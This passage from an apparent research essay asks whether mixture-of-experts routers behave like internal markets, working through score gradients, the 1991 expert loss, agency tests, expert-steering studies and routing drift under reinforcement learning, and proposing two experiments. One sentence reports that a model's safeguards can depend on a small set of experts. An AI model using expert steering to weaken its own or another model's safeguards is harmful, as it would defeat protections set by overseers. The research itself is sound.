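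The bidder writes the plan, but its rivals largely determine the plan's value. Before revisions were added, the largest model contributed most to the system's accuracy at every level of difficulty, even where smaller models won more of the tasks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its role as a judge. Results got worse when the models' scores for their own plans were removed. This suggests that self-assessment adds some information, but the removal also left each plan with one fewer judge. In Economy of Minds, by contrast, letting the language model choose the bids worked less well than using fixed bids.

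## Whether an expert has a payoff or wealth of its own

Autonomy-of-Experts lets an expert's own computation set its score, which acts as a bid, but this does not give the expert a payoff. A bidder in an internal market gains or loses by winning, and its results change what it can do later. Neither happens to an expert in a trained language model, because its parameters no longer change and it keeps nothing from one token to the next. Any payoff has to come during training, which changes both the router's scores and the experts.

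### What training does to a selected expert's score

In a layer that applies the softmax after selection, the gate weights gᵢ of the selected experts sum to 1 and the output is y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x). Let L be the prediction error and v its gradient with respect to y. The inner product v · Eᵢ(x) is the rate at which L changes as gᵢ increases with the other weights fixed. If it is negative, a slightly larger gᵢ would reduce the error.

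Raising one expert's score also lowers the other experts' gate weights. With δᵢⱼ equal to 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, the softmax changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial h_i} = g_j(\delta_{ij} - g_i)$$

Adding up the effects on the error gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j (v \cdot E_j)\, g_j(\delta_{ij} - g_i) = g_i \; v \cdot (E_i - y)$$

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use the same expression for a layer in which every expert runs.

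Suppose the router selects two experts with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Inner product of v with the expert's output | −1 | 0.5 |
| Inner product of v with the mixed output | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gradient on the expert's score | 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so expert 1's score rises and expert 2's falls. If the token's vector is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.02, training adds 0.02 × 0.36 × (2, 1) to the router's vector for expert 1, which raises that expert's score for the token by 0.036. The opposite update to the vector for expert 2 lowers its score by the same amount. If the same token appeared again with nothing else changed, the gate weights would be about 0.617 and 0.383.

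An expert that lowers the error more than the mixture does therefore gets a higher score next time. If expert 2's inner product had been −0.5, expert 2 would have helped lower the error, but the average would have been −0.8, so its score would still have fallen.

The comparison needs at least two selected experts. With only one, the softmax after selection always gives it a weight of 1, so y equals its output and the router gets zero gradient from the prediction error. Applying the softmax before selection avoids this, but it also changes the scores of experts that didn't run. For an idle expert m, the gradient is −pₘ(v · y), which doesn't depend on what m would have output. Its score rises whenever scaling up the layer's output slightly would increase the error.

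### Gradients as prices

The gradient on an expert's score resembles a payoff because it depends on how the expert did against its competitors and affects its later influence. The best argument that it is a payoff starts from the prices in a supply chain.

The essay *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* describes companies that turn natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into plastic and plastic into boxes. Each company maximises its profit and is too small to affect prices. In equilibrium, the price of a material equals the price of the product made from it multiplied by the extra output from one more unit of the material. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, also starts at the final result and multiplies by one derivative at each step back.

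For example, suppose one firm makes √x units of plastic from x units of gas, and another makes three boxes from each unit of plastic. If a box costs 1, plastic costs 3. When the first firm uses 4 units of gas, its marginal output is 0.25 units of plastic per unit of gas, so gas costs 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The two firms together turn x units of gas into 3√x boxes, and the derivative of 3√x at x = 4 is also 0.75.

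Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend this to their wide markets, where agents trade many goods at once. Once the trading partners are determined, backpropagating the consumers' bids through the network of trades gives every price.

The same reasoning covers learning. Treat each layer of a network as a firm that buys the vector a, turns it into f(a; θ) and sells the result, where θ stands for the layer's parameters. At input prices p and output prices q, its profit is

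$$\pi = q \cdot f(a;\theta) - p \cdot a$$

The final consumer's utility is minus the prediction error, and q is the gradient of that utility with respect to the layer's output. If the firm changes θ slightly, its profit changes at the rate q · ∂f/∂θ, which by the chain rule is also the rate at which the consumer's utility changes. This gives the theorem that when every firm in a chain follows the gradient of its own profit at the current prices, the whole chain performs gradient descent on the prediction error.

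The theorem requires differentiable production functions and goods that flow in one direction without loops. Each firm must also treat prices as fixed when it adjusts its parameters, even though the adjustment will change those prices. An exact match also requires activations that are never negative, because a firm can't ship a negative quantity of a good.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the gate weights act as the shares of a good that go to competing firms. Expert i's payoff per unit of gate weight is −v · Eᵢ. In the example, this is 1 for expert 1 and −0.5 for expert 2, and the weighted average is 0.4. Training raises an expert's score in proportion to its gate weight and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. The scores stop changing when all the selected experts have the same payoff per unit. Xu and colleagues state this condition for any group of experts with positive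 weights, and it corresponds to the law of one price in economics.

These prices give the market view a measure of what an expert's output is worth to the final prediction. The balancing rules lacked this because their prices measure crowding.

The derivation doesn't include wealth. It uses only the slope of profit, which sets the direction of the update. Firms don't accumulate profit, and no budget limits what they can buy. A complete theory would start from firms with budgets and derive how their shares change, instead of assuming the rule for those changes as the theorem does. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give their agents wealth, but their markets don't learn by gradient descent.

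### One objective for every component

The main objection is that the theorem applies to every layer of an ordinary dense network, where nothing gets selected. *Cortical prediction markets* (2014) shows that even a single neuron, in a simplified version of standard models, behaves like a rational agent maximising a score, with expected utilities encoded in its connection weights. If a neuron can have a payoff in this sense, having a payoff does not make an expert a bidder.

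Experts compete in a way that neurons in a dense layer don't, because gate weights sum to 1 and one expert's weight can rise only if another's falls. But the same is true of earlier tokens in attention, the part of a language model that combines information from them. Attention also uses a softmax to set the weights in a sum, so its scores have the same gradient, with earlier tokens in place of experts. Few people would say that an earlier word bids for attention and profits from getting it, so this competition alone is not a good reason to say that experts do.

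Chang and colleagues' second objection is that the weights of a network trained by backpropagation all belong to one optimisation problem, "without independent local optimization problems". They compare training on a single objective to a command economy, in which one central authority determines what gets produced and who gets the credit. In their own system, each primitive has its own utility.

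This is compatible with the theorem, even though every firm in it maximises its own profit, because the theorem's prices come from the shared objective and each firm ignores its own effect on them. Without that restriction, maximising profit conflicts with reducing prediction error.

Suppose a single component has output z, a target of 10 and an error of ½(10 − z)². The marginal price of output is 10 − z, so the component's revenue is z(10 − z). A seller maximizing revenue would stop at z = 5, where it earns 25. Gradient descent continues to z = 10, where the error, price and revenue are all zero.

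The defender can reply that competition also stops small firms from holding back output, since rivals would step in. But a layer may run only two experts for a token, and one may have more than half the weight. A firm with that share would have market power. The training rule disregards an expert's effect on the price however large its share is, just as a planner would instruct a factory to disregard its own.

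The theorem is correct and gives the score gradient a useful economic meaning, but the objections to saying that an expert has something of its own to gain are stronger. The payoff the theorem describes applies equally to components that nobody would call bidders, and no component ever puts this payoff ahead of the shared result.

### The 1991 loss, which gave each expert its own error

The shared objective was a design choice, and the first mixture of experts made a different one. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, compared two ways of measuring error. Let d be the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i, pᵢ its weight and y = Σ pᵢoᵢ the mixed output. The first measure compares the target with the mixture, while the second compares it with each expert separately and averages the results:

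$$E_{\text{mixed}} = \| d - y \|^2 \qquad\qquad E_{\text{own}} = \sum_i p_i \, \| d - o_i \|^2$$

Under the first measure, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, so changing one expert changes what all the others should do. Jacobs and colleagues wanted experts "to compete rather than cooperate", and the second measure requires each expert to produce the whole answer.

The gradients on the score of expert i are

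$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{mixed}}}{\partial h_i} = 2 p_i \,(y - d)\cdot(o_i - y) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{own}}}{\partial h_i} = p_i \big( \|d - o_i\|^2 - E_{\text{own}} \big)$$

The first is the formula for today's layers, with v = 2(y − d). The second compares an expert's error with the weighted average of all the experts' errors.

Suppose the target is 0 and three experts with equal weights produce 0, −6 and 9. The mixed output is 1.

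| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | −6 | 9 |
| Own squared error | 0 | 36 | 81 |
| Gradient on score, mixed error | −0.67 | −4.67 | 5.33 |
| Gradient on score, own errors | −13 | −1 | 14 |
| Gradient on output, mixed error | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gradient on output, own errors | 0 | −4 | 6 |

Expert A's answer is correct. With separate errors, its score rises the most and its output doesn't change. With the mixed error, B's score rises seven times as much as A's, because B's mistake offsets C's. Training on the mixed error also pushes all three outputs down by the same amount, which moves A away from the correct answer. So the mixed error rewards an expert for improving the combined output, even if its own answer is bad.

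The two measures differ by the spread of the experts around the mixture:

$$E_{\text{own}} = E_{\text{mixed}} + \sum_i p_i \,\| o_i - y \|^2$$

In the example, this is 39 = 1 + 38. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) uses a similar split between individual losses and diversity. In its training rule, experts learn only from their own weighted performance, and a separate setting determines whether the routers also learn from diversity. Designers can therefore still give each expert an error of its own.

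Jacobs and colleagues used a third measure in their experiments, which also weights each expert's update by how well that expert fits the case compared with the others. If two experts have equal gate weights and their outputs are at distances of 1.5 and 3 from the target, the second measure gives gradients of sizes 1.5 and 3 on those outputs, so the worse expert changes faster. With the third measure, the sizes are about 1.45 and 0.10, so the better expert gets nearly all the training.

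They tested this on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, with two acoustic measurements per vowel. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary between classes. The results averaged 25 runs:

| System | Correct on new speakers | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

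The experts learned in about half as many passes as ordinary networks but were no more accurate. The table doesn't include experts trained on the mixed error, so it doesn't show how much of the speed came from competition. On this small task, competition produced two or three specialists in every run and left the other experts unused, with weights of practically zero. Later balancing methods try to prevent this imbalance.

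The 1991 experts come closer to having payoffs than today's do. Once the gate has set the weights, each expert has its own optimisation problem, and the other experts can't reverse the direction in which it should change. But the experts exchange nothing, and they still don't pay for the right to answer.

Using this loss in a language model would take a lot of computation. A layer in the middle of the network has no desired output of its own, so its experts can be evaluated only by the final prediction. Computing a separate error for each expert would require running the rest of the network once for every selected expert in every layer, whereas using their mixed output requires only one run.

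### Whether past success works like wealth

Training does leave a record of the tokens an expert has won. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) shows that the router's vector for an expert and each row of the expert's first weight matrix both accumulate a weighted sum of the token vectors the expert has processed. If the expert did well on those tokens, the router becomes more likely to send it similar ones. The expert's own weights also adapt to the tokens it processed.

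The advantage is also self-reinforcing. The gradient on expert i's output is gᵢv, so training pushes the outputs of all the selected experts in the same direction, in proportion to their gate weights. If training could adjust each output directly with a small step ε, v · Eᵢ would fall by εgᵢ‖v‖². If two equally useful experts had gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first would improve 1.5 times as much as the second in one step, and its score would then start to rise.

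Han and Zhong call this loop a "self-perpetuating cycle". It resembles money earning more money, but differs from wealth in three ways.

First, an expert pays nothing to win, whereas a Hayek agent loses wealth when it makes a bad purchase. The expert's score may fall afterwards if it does worse than the mixture, but that is a penalty for poor results, not a charge for winning. The two score changes in the earlier example cancel out because a softmax depends on differences between scores, not because expert 2 pays expert 1. Such a payment would also go the wrong way for an auction, since the more successful bidder would receive it.

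Second, past success helps an expert only with some kinds of token. The update in the example adds (0.0144, 0.0072) to the router's vector for expert 1. This raises the expert's score by 0.036 for the token (2, 1), leaves it unchanged for the token (−1, 2) and lowers it by about 0.022 for the token (−2, 1). A Hayek agent, by contrast, can spend money earned in one situation in any other.

Third, gate weights grow differently from reinvested wealth. Suppose bidders reinvest everything, and let rᵢ be bidder i's rate of return and r̄ the average return, weighted by wealth. The logarithm of bidder i's share of total wealth then grows at the rate rᵢ − r̄. In a softmax, an expert's score corresponds to that logarithm, but under gradient descent it grows at the rate gᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where gᵢ is the expert's gate weight. The extra factor gᵢ slows the growth of experts that start with little weight.

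Xu and colleagues work out what this means for an expert that has fallen out of favour. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, its recovery time is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its starting weight. Under the rule for reinvested wealth, the time grows only with the logarithm of that number. For an advantage of 1, their equations give these times to reach a weight of one half:

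| Starting weight | Reinvested wealth | Gradient descent on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

A bidder with little wealth but good results can therefore recover quickly, while an expert with equally good results but a low routing weight may keep that low weight for a long time. The equations assume continuous training on a single input with every expert running. Recovery is even harder in a top-k layer, because an expert outside the top k doesn't run, so training can't detect any advantage it has.

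The same study proves that the exclusion is temporary in a simple model where all the experts share one target and training adjusts their outputs directly. As the mixture approaches the target, the shared error and the resulting updates shrink, and every expert ends up with some positive weight. An expert therefore stops gaining once the layer gets its answers right, whereas the agent that finishes a task in Hayek collects the reward every time. An expert in a perfectly trained layer has no income of any kind, so it also differs from an established firm in a competitive market, which makes no net profit but still has revenue and costs.

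### Credit for work that another expert did

An account is useful only if earnings reach the bidder that did the work. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program often writes the answers while another computes the updates. The two can use different numerical precision or slightly different versions of the model, so they may route the same token to different experts. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expert that helped write an answer may then get no direct update from it, while an expert that took no part gets one.

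An earlier method, Rollout Routing Replay, makes the training program reuse the experts that the generating program used for each answer. Jin and colleagues instead let the current router choose the experts, and discard the 8% of answers for which the two programs' use of experts differs most. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, generating answers and updating the model in parallel. Their method's best accuracy, averaged over two years of the AIME competition, was 4.5 points higher than with replay.

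If experts had accounts, paying one for another's work would be a serious fault, and replay should do better because it credits the experts that acted. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since the new method also corrects for differences in token probabilities and the replay run did not. Still, training worked well without matching each reward to the experts that acted, as long as it excluded the worst mismatches.

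### Biases that move against the winner

DeepSeek's balancing bias is the closest thing to spending in a mixture-of-experts layer. It carries over from batch to batch, affects later selection, and falls when an expert receives too many tokens. The router's vector for an expert records income but no expenses, so a defender of the market view could add the bias to the affinity score computed from that vector. The sum behaves much like a bank balance, rising when the expert helps the prediction and falling when it takes on too much work.

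An expert's accumulated bias doesn't behave like wealth, however. The bias stays the same when the expert receives exactly its quota, however many tokens that is, whereas a Hayek agent pays for every turn. If the expert exceeds its quota, its bias falls by the same fixed step whether the extra tokens helped or hurt. An idle expert's bias rises by that step even though the expert has done nothing useful. The rule doesn't compare an expert's usefulness with the reductions in its bias.

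The bias also works against the growth that wealth allows in Hayek, where an agent that keeps earning more than it pays can afford higher bids and eventually creates copies of itself. Under DeepSeek's rule, a successful expert loses its surplus tokens and keeps the same size and quota, however much it has contributed to the model's predictions.

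## Whether any expert's selection depends on a goal

DeepSeek's biases respond to load, and the router's vectors respond to prediction error. Load and error both depend on which experts win, so routing does respond to consequences in some sense. A stricter test is to hold the token and its context fixed, change what follows when an expert wins, and check whether the expert's score changes. If the score changes, and the changed consequence affects a goal the expert has, the score is a goal-based bid.

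### Kenton's definition of an agent

The test is based on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. A mouse that tries to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that tries to go left finds it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

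If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently had they known what the heater would do. DeepSeek's balancing rule behaves like the thermostat. If a bug caused experts with a lower bias to receive more tokens, the rule would still lower the bias of an overloaded expert, which would overload it further.

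Kenton and colleagues treat systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't count as one, because its parameters no longer change.

The procedure also identifies what an agent values for its own sake. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer adapt to changes in the ice, so position matters only as a means to the cheese. The procedure then assigns all decisions that serve the same valued outcome to one agent. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, every expert's score responds to the same prediction error, so the procedure would find a single agent made up of the model and its training process. This result assumes that the experts aren't separate agents with one shared goal, because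 the procedure would count such a team as a single agent. But such a team wouldn't be an internal market, because bidders in a market need payoffs of their own.

### What a score can respond to

Once a model is trained, the router's vectors are fixed, so changing the reward for an answer without changing the text doesn't change the affinity scores.

Kenton and colleagues require that the system have some way to learn of the change in consequences, because otherwise the test would be impossible to pass. Even a person with exactly the same information as before would have no reason to act differently. One can tell a person about the change, and the mouse can learn of it from repeated trials. A router can learn of it through further training, so a fair test changes the consequences during training and compares the scores on the same text afterwards.

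The layer also lacks the information a decision rule would need. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers facts about cause and effect from the points at which an optimal decision rule switches actions as its environment changes, so a rule that adapts this well must depend on those facts. Nothing in the layer estimates how being selected would affect an expert. Even in Autonomy-of-Experts, where every expert starts processing the token before any are selected, the score is computed from the token's vector alone.

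A prompt can describe a reward, and the token's vector may then contain a forecast of which answer will earn it. Routing might respond to this forecast. But the forecast would come from earlier layers that serve the whole model, and it would concern the model's success, not the expert's. The method in *RouterInterp* estimates how removing a feature from the vector would affect each expert's selection. Applying it to features that track expected reward could help researchers find cases where routing responds to such a forecast.

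### Experts linked to behaviours

The nearest positive evidence comes from studies that identify experts with a behaviour and then turn them up or down. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts that run mainly when DeepSeek-R1 produces the marker that opens its reasoning. They then multiplied the gate weights of the top two by 64 whenever the router selected them. They did the same with Qwen3-235B, using two of its own experts. The number of problems solved on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, out of 30 each, was:

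| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two experts reinforced | 25 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B, two experts reinforced | 26 | 22 |

The gains amount to two or three problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues chose the multiplier and the number of experts using the 2024 problems, so only the 2025 results are a fair test. On the 2025 problems, a prompt also raised DeepSeek-R1's score by three. The effect of the multiplier was erratic: on the 2024 problems, a multiplier of 4 gave 25 correct answers, 8 gave 22, and 64 gave 25. Two random experts gave between 19 and 23. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct.

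Even a large and reliable gain would not show whether any expert's selection depends on a goal, because the multiplier acts only after the router has selected the experts. It changes only how much each selected expert's output counts.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, did change selection. They gave models the same questions with and without a document containing the answer. For each expert, they calculated how much more often it ran on the question's tokens when the document was present. They then moved the experts with the largest positive differences to the top of the router's ranking and those with the largest negative differences to the bottom. For example, when a document falsely stated that Google had developed the iPod, Qwen3 first answered "Apple" and after the change answered "Google". The percentages of answers that followed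 the document, before and after, were:

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Answer missing from the document | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Altered facts, FaithEval | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Altered facts, TriviaQA | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Altered facts, MQuake | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
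| Ordinary reading questions (control) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

This is better evidence that selection matters, because most scores rose while the control hardly changed. The largest gain across all six models was 27 points. Fayyaz and colleagues also report that a model's safeguards can depend on a limited set of its experts.

However, the test for goals holds the context fixed, and the two sets of prompts differ in context. The experts' scores changed because the model had read a document, not because following the document had become more rewarding.

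### Control is not a stake

Steering experiments start with an expert's selection and measure its effects. They don't show whether those effects influence the selection, which a goal-based bid would require. Similarly, removing a rock from a pipe would show how much the rock controls the flow, but not whether it is there in order to block the water.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, show how strong the first kind of influence can be. They chose one expert in each of many layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and added a constant to its score, which amounts to raising its bid from outside. When they routed a colon in computer code to the experts that usually handle the colon in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. When they used random experts instead, the share was 0.018.

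Topics were harder to influence than digits. Experts linked to Chinese words about religion made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as random experts did, but this raised their probability only from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits persist because each one makes the next more likely. Raising the scores for only the first four tokens brought the share of digits to 0.60.

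The experiments also separated the effect of the expert from the effect of its gate weight. With a weight close to what a winning expert normally gets, the religion expert made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unaltered model, while a random expert had no such effect. So the experts differ in what they do, but none raised its own score.

An association with a behaviour may not even show that an expert controls it. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, sorted the sentences in models' written reasoning into six types, including planning, execution and reflection, and found the experts most associated with each. One would expect that suppressing the reflection experts would cut needless checking. On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

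| Suppressed experts | Change in length |
|---|---|
| Planning | −22% |
| Restatement | +1% |
| Reflection | +5% |
| Execution | +52% |

Only suppressing the planning experts shortened the text, and the model kept planning. At 314 points after a first answer in Qwen3.6's reasoning, the researchers generated the next stretch both with and without suppression. Suppression reduced the number of times the next plan was to try a new approach from 23 to 11, and increased the number of times it was to finish from 23 to 68. Across four models and four tests, suppression cut the text by a median of 30.4% and never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, whereas suppressing or promoting the same number of random experts lengthened the text in 14 of 16 cases.

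Wang, Fayyaz and Peng state that such associations alone do not establish what an expert controls. They also found that boosting experts did not reliably improve accuracy, which is another reason to doubt the gains in the AIME study.

### Routing under reinforcement learning

A goal explicitly enters training through reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group, and training makes the tokens of better answers more likely. GRPO weights each update by the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the answer.

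Changes in routing disturb this ratio. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that about 10% of the experts selected for the same token differ after an update. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) notes that switching experts can change a token's probability drastically even if the model's overall behaviour stays similar.

The Qwen team reports in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that this volatility can stop GRPO from converging. Its earlier remedy was to reuse the old model's routing during training, at a cost in memory and communication. The paper's new method, GSPO, instead compares the probabilities of whole answers. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the ratio is

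$$s = \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \right)^{1/|y|}$$

Suppose that ten tokens in a 100-token answer become half as likely because their experts changed, while the other 90 stay the same. Each of the ten has a ratio of 0.5, but GSPO uses the geometric mean over the whole answer, which is 0.5 to the power 0.1, or about 0.93. Averaging makes training less sensitive to switches in experts but doesn't prevent them, so *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* objects that GSPO leaves the drift in routing unresolved.

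*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes routing changes caused by updates to the model from those caused by numerical differences between the generating and training programs. The latter have nothing to do with learning, so a figure like 10% is not by itself evidence that experts respond to rewards.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that rounding matters most where two experts have nearly equal scores. If expert 2 leads expert 7 by 0.001 in one program, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order in the other. These flips involve no goal, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes training software, notes that they occur independently at every layer and for every token.

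Rollout Routing Replay, the method that Jin and colleagues tried to improve on, comes from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). If Iᵢ is 1 for experts that ran when the model wrote the answer and 0 for the others, the gate weights in training are

$$g_i = \frac{I_i \, e^{h_i}}{\sum_j I_j \, e^{h_j}}$$

The selection comes from the record, but the scores hᵢ come from the model in training, so the reward can still change them.

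Reports disagree about how much replay helps. The ZAYA1-8B team calls it the most important change for stability specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Relax* (2026) found that replay cut the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but rewards rose in the same way with or without it. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10, while a later run on the same model remained stable for all 50 steps. *Miles v0.1* adds that replay may do little when a system generates answers and trains in parallel, because the mismatch then has many other causes. The benefit seems to depend on the training set-up, as one would expect of a numerical problem.

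### How a reward reaches the scores

Rewards do change routing, and the formula for the gradient on a score shows how. Let A be an answer's advantage and u the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the layer's output y. If the selected experts' gate weights sum to 1, a simple policy-gradient update changes expert i's score in proportion to

$$A \; g_i \; u \cdot (E_i - y)$$

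Suppose expert 1 has a gate weight of 0.6 and u · (E₁ − y) is 0.6. Training raises the expert's score by an amount proportional to 0.36 if the advantage is 1, and lowers it by the same amount if the advantage is −1. With the same prompt, answer and expert output, the reward alone determines the direction of the change. The score together with its training process therefore passes the first part of the test.

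It fails the second part, whether the consequence matters to the expert. The advantage A is calculated for the whole answer, so it is the same for every expert that processed any of the answer's tokens, in any layer. An expert that contributed nothing useful to a successful answer can't lose anything that another expert keeps. The 10% figure also can't measure this effect, because any update moves tokens from one expert to another, whatever the reward.

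None of these studies tests whether an expert's score depends on what the expert itself gains, or looks for strategic behaviour in experts. Two experiments could do so with modest resources.

### Experiment 1: change the reward and keep the prompt

The first experiment would measure how much of the change in routing is due to the goal:

1. Make several copies of one trained model and give them the same prompts.
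2. Reward some copies for answers that contain a number and others for answers that don't. Give the remaining copies random rewards.
3. Afterwards, run all the copies on the same fixed texts, using one program so that rounding can't differ, and record every expert's score.
4. Repeat step 3 with the token vectors from the original model. Any difference that remains must come from the router's own vectors, not from earlier layers.

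The relevant measure is how much more the selections differ between copies with opposite rewards than between copies with the same reward but different random seeds.

*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already provides much of the method needed to test whether an expert's selection depends on a goal. It makes a model try different experts on the same prompt, records which were used, and replays those choices in training, so that the reward directly affects the selection of the experts that produced the rewarded output. Running this method twice with opposite rewards would provide the main comparison.

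| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Routing is only load allocation | Opposite rewards change selection no more than a new random seed does |
| Balanced routing is a market | Scores follow the reward, and the biases of newly popular experts fall until the load is even |
| A market needs bidders with a stake | Scores follow the model's reward, which is not a payoff to any expert |
| Any network trained by gradient descent is a market | Scores follow the reward, and so do the weights of an ordinary layer |

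Given the gradient formula, the scores will probably follow the reward, so the experiment could provide evidence mainly against the strictest version of the load-allocation view. Distinguishing among the other three requires a consequence that affects only one expert.

### Experiment 2: give experts their own losses and budgets

The eight-language testbed of Falke and colleagues would suit this. Its standard model has a single expert layer and 270 million parameters, 50 million of them active. Its measures of specialisation and load settle within the first 25% to 30% of training, so short runs would be enough.

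Each expert would compute its own bid from the token's vector, and the four highest bidders would run. An expert's income would be the amount by which the prediction error would rise without it. Measuring this would require rerunning everything after the expert layer, which is many layers in a deep model but little computation here. Each winner would pay the highest losing bid. The four experts' contributions may not sum to their joint improvement, so the program would have to rescale them to avoid creating money. Bids would also need some randomness, as in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, because a hard choice of winners provides no usable gradient for training.

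Separating the two ingredients requires four versions:

| | No budget | Bids limited by past earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bids trained on the shared error | Close to an ordinary router | Budget only |
| Bids trained on the expert's own profit | Own loss only | Full internal market |

Partway through training, the researchers would halve what one expert earns on German tokens, without changing the texts or the model's error. Suppose this expert lowers the error on a German token by 0.3 and the highest losing bid is 0.2. At first, the expert earns 0.3 for winning and pays 0.2, so it gains 0.1. After the change, it would earn only 0.15 for winning and lose 0.05. Its truthful bid therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and it no longer wins the token.

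In the version closest to an ordinary router, the expert's selection should not change. If the expert has a budget but its bids don't depend on its profit, it becomes poorer and may lose tokens in every language. If its bids do depend on its profit, they should fall for German and stay about the same for Thai, at least while it has money. Such a selective change would make the bids goal-based in the full sense, because the model's own error would not explain it.

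Success would show that engineers can build such experts, but not that current models contain them. The experts might also learn to bid by recognising each language's characters, which would limit what the results imply for harder tasks.

The views differ more clearly over whether the market would improve the model. If routing is only load allocation, the full market should predict text no better than an ordinary router with an equally even load. Someone who thinks markets need bidders with a stake would expect the full market to come closest to the reference router, and the versions with only one ingredient to do worse. If balanced routing is already a market, the auction should reach much the same assignment as DeepSeek's biases. If the gradient view is right, bids trained on profit will match ordinary routing while every expert's gate weight is small, and will diverge when one expert's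 share is large enough for it to profit by holding back.
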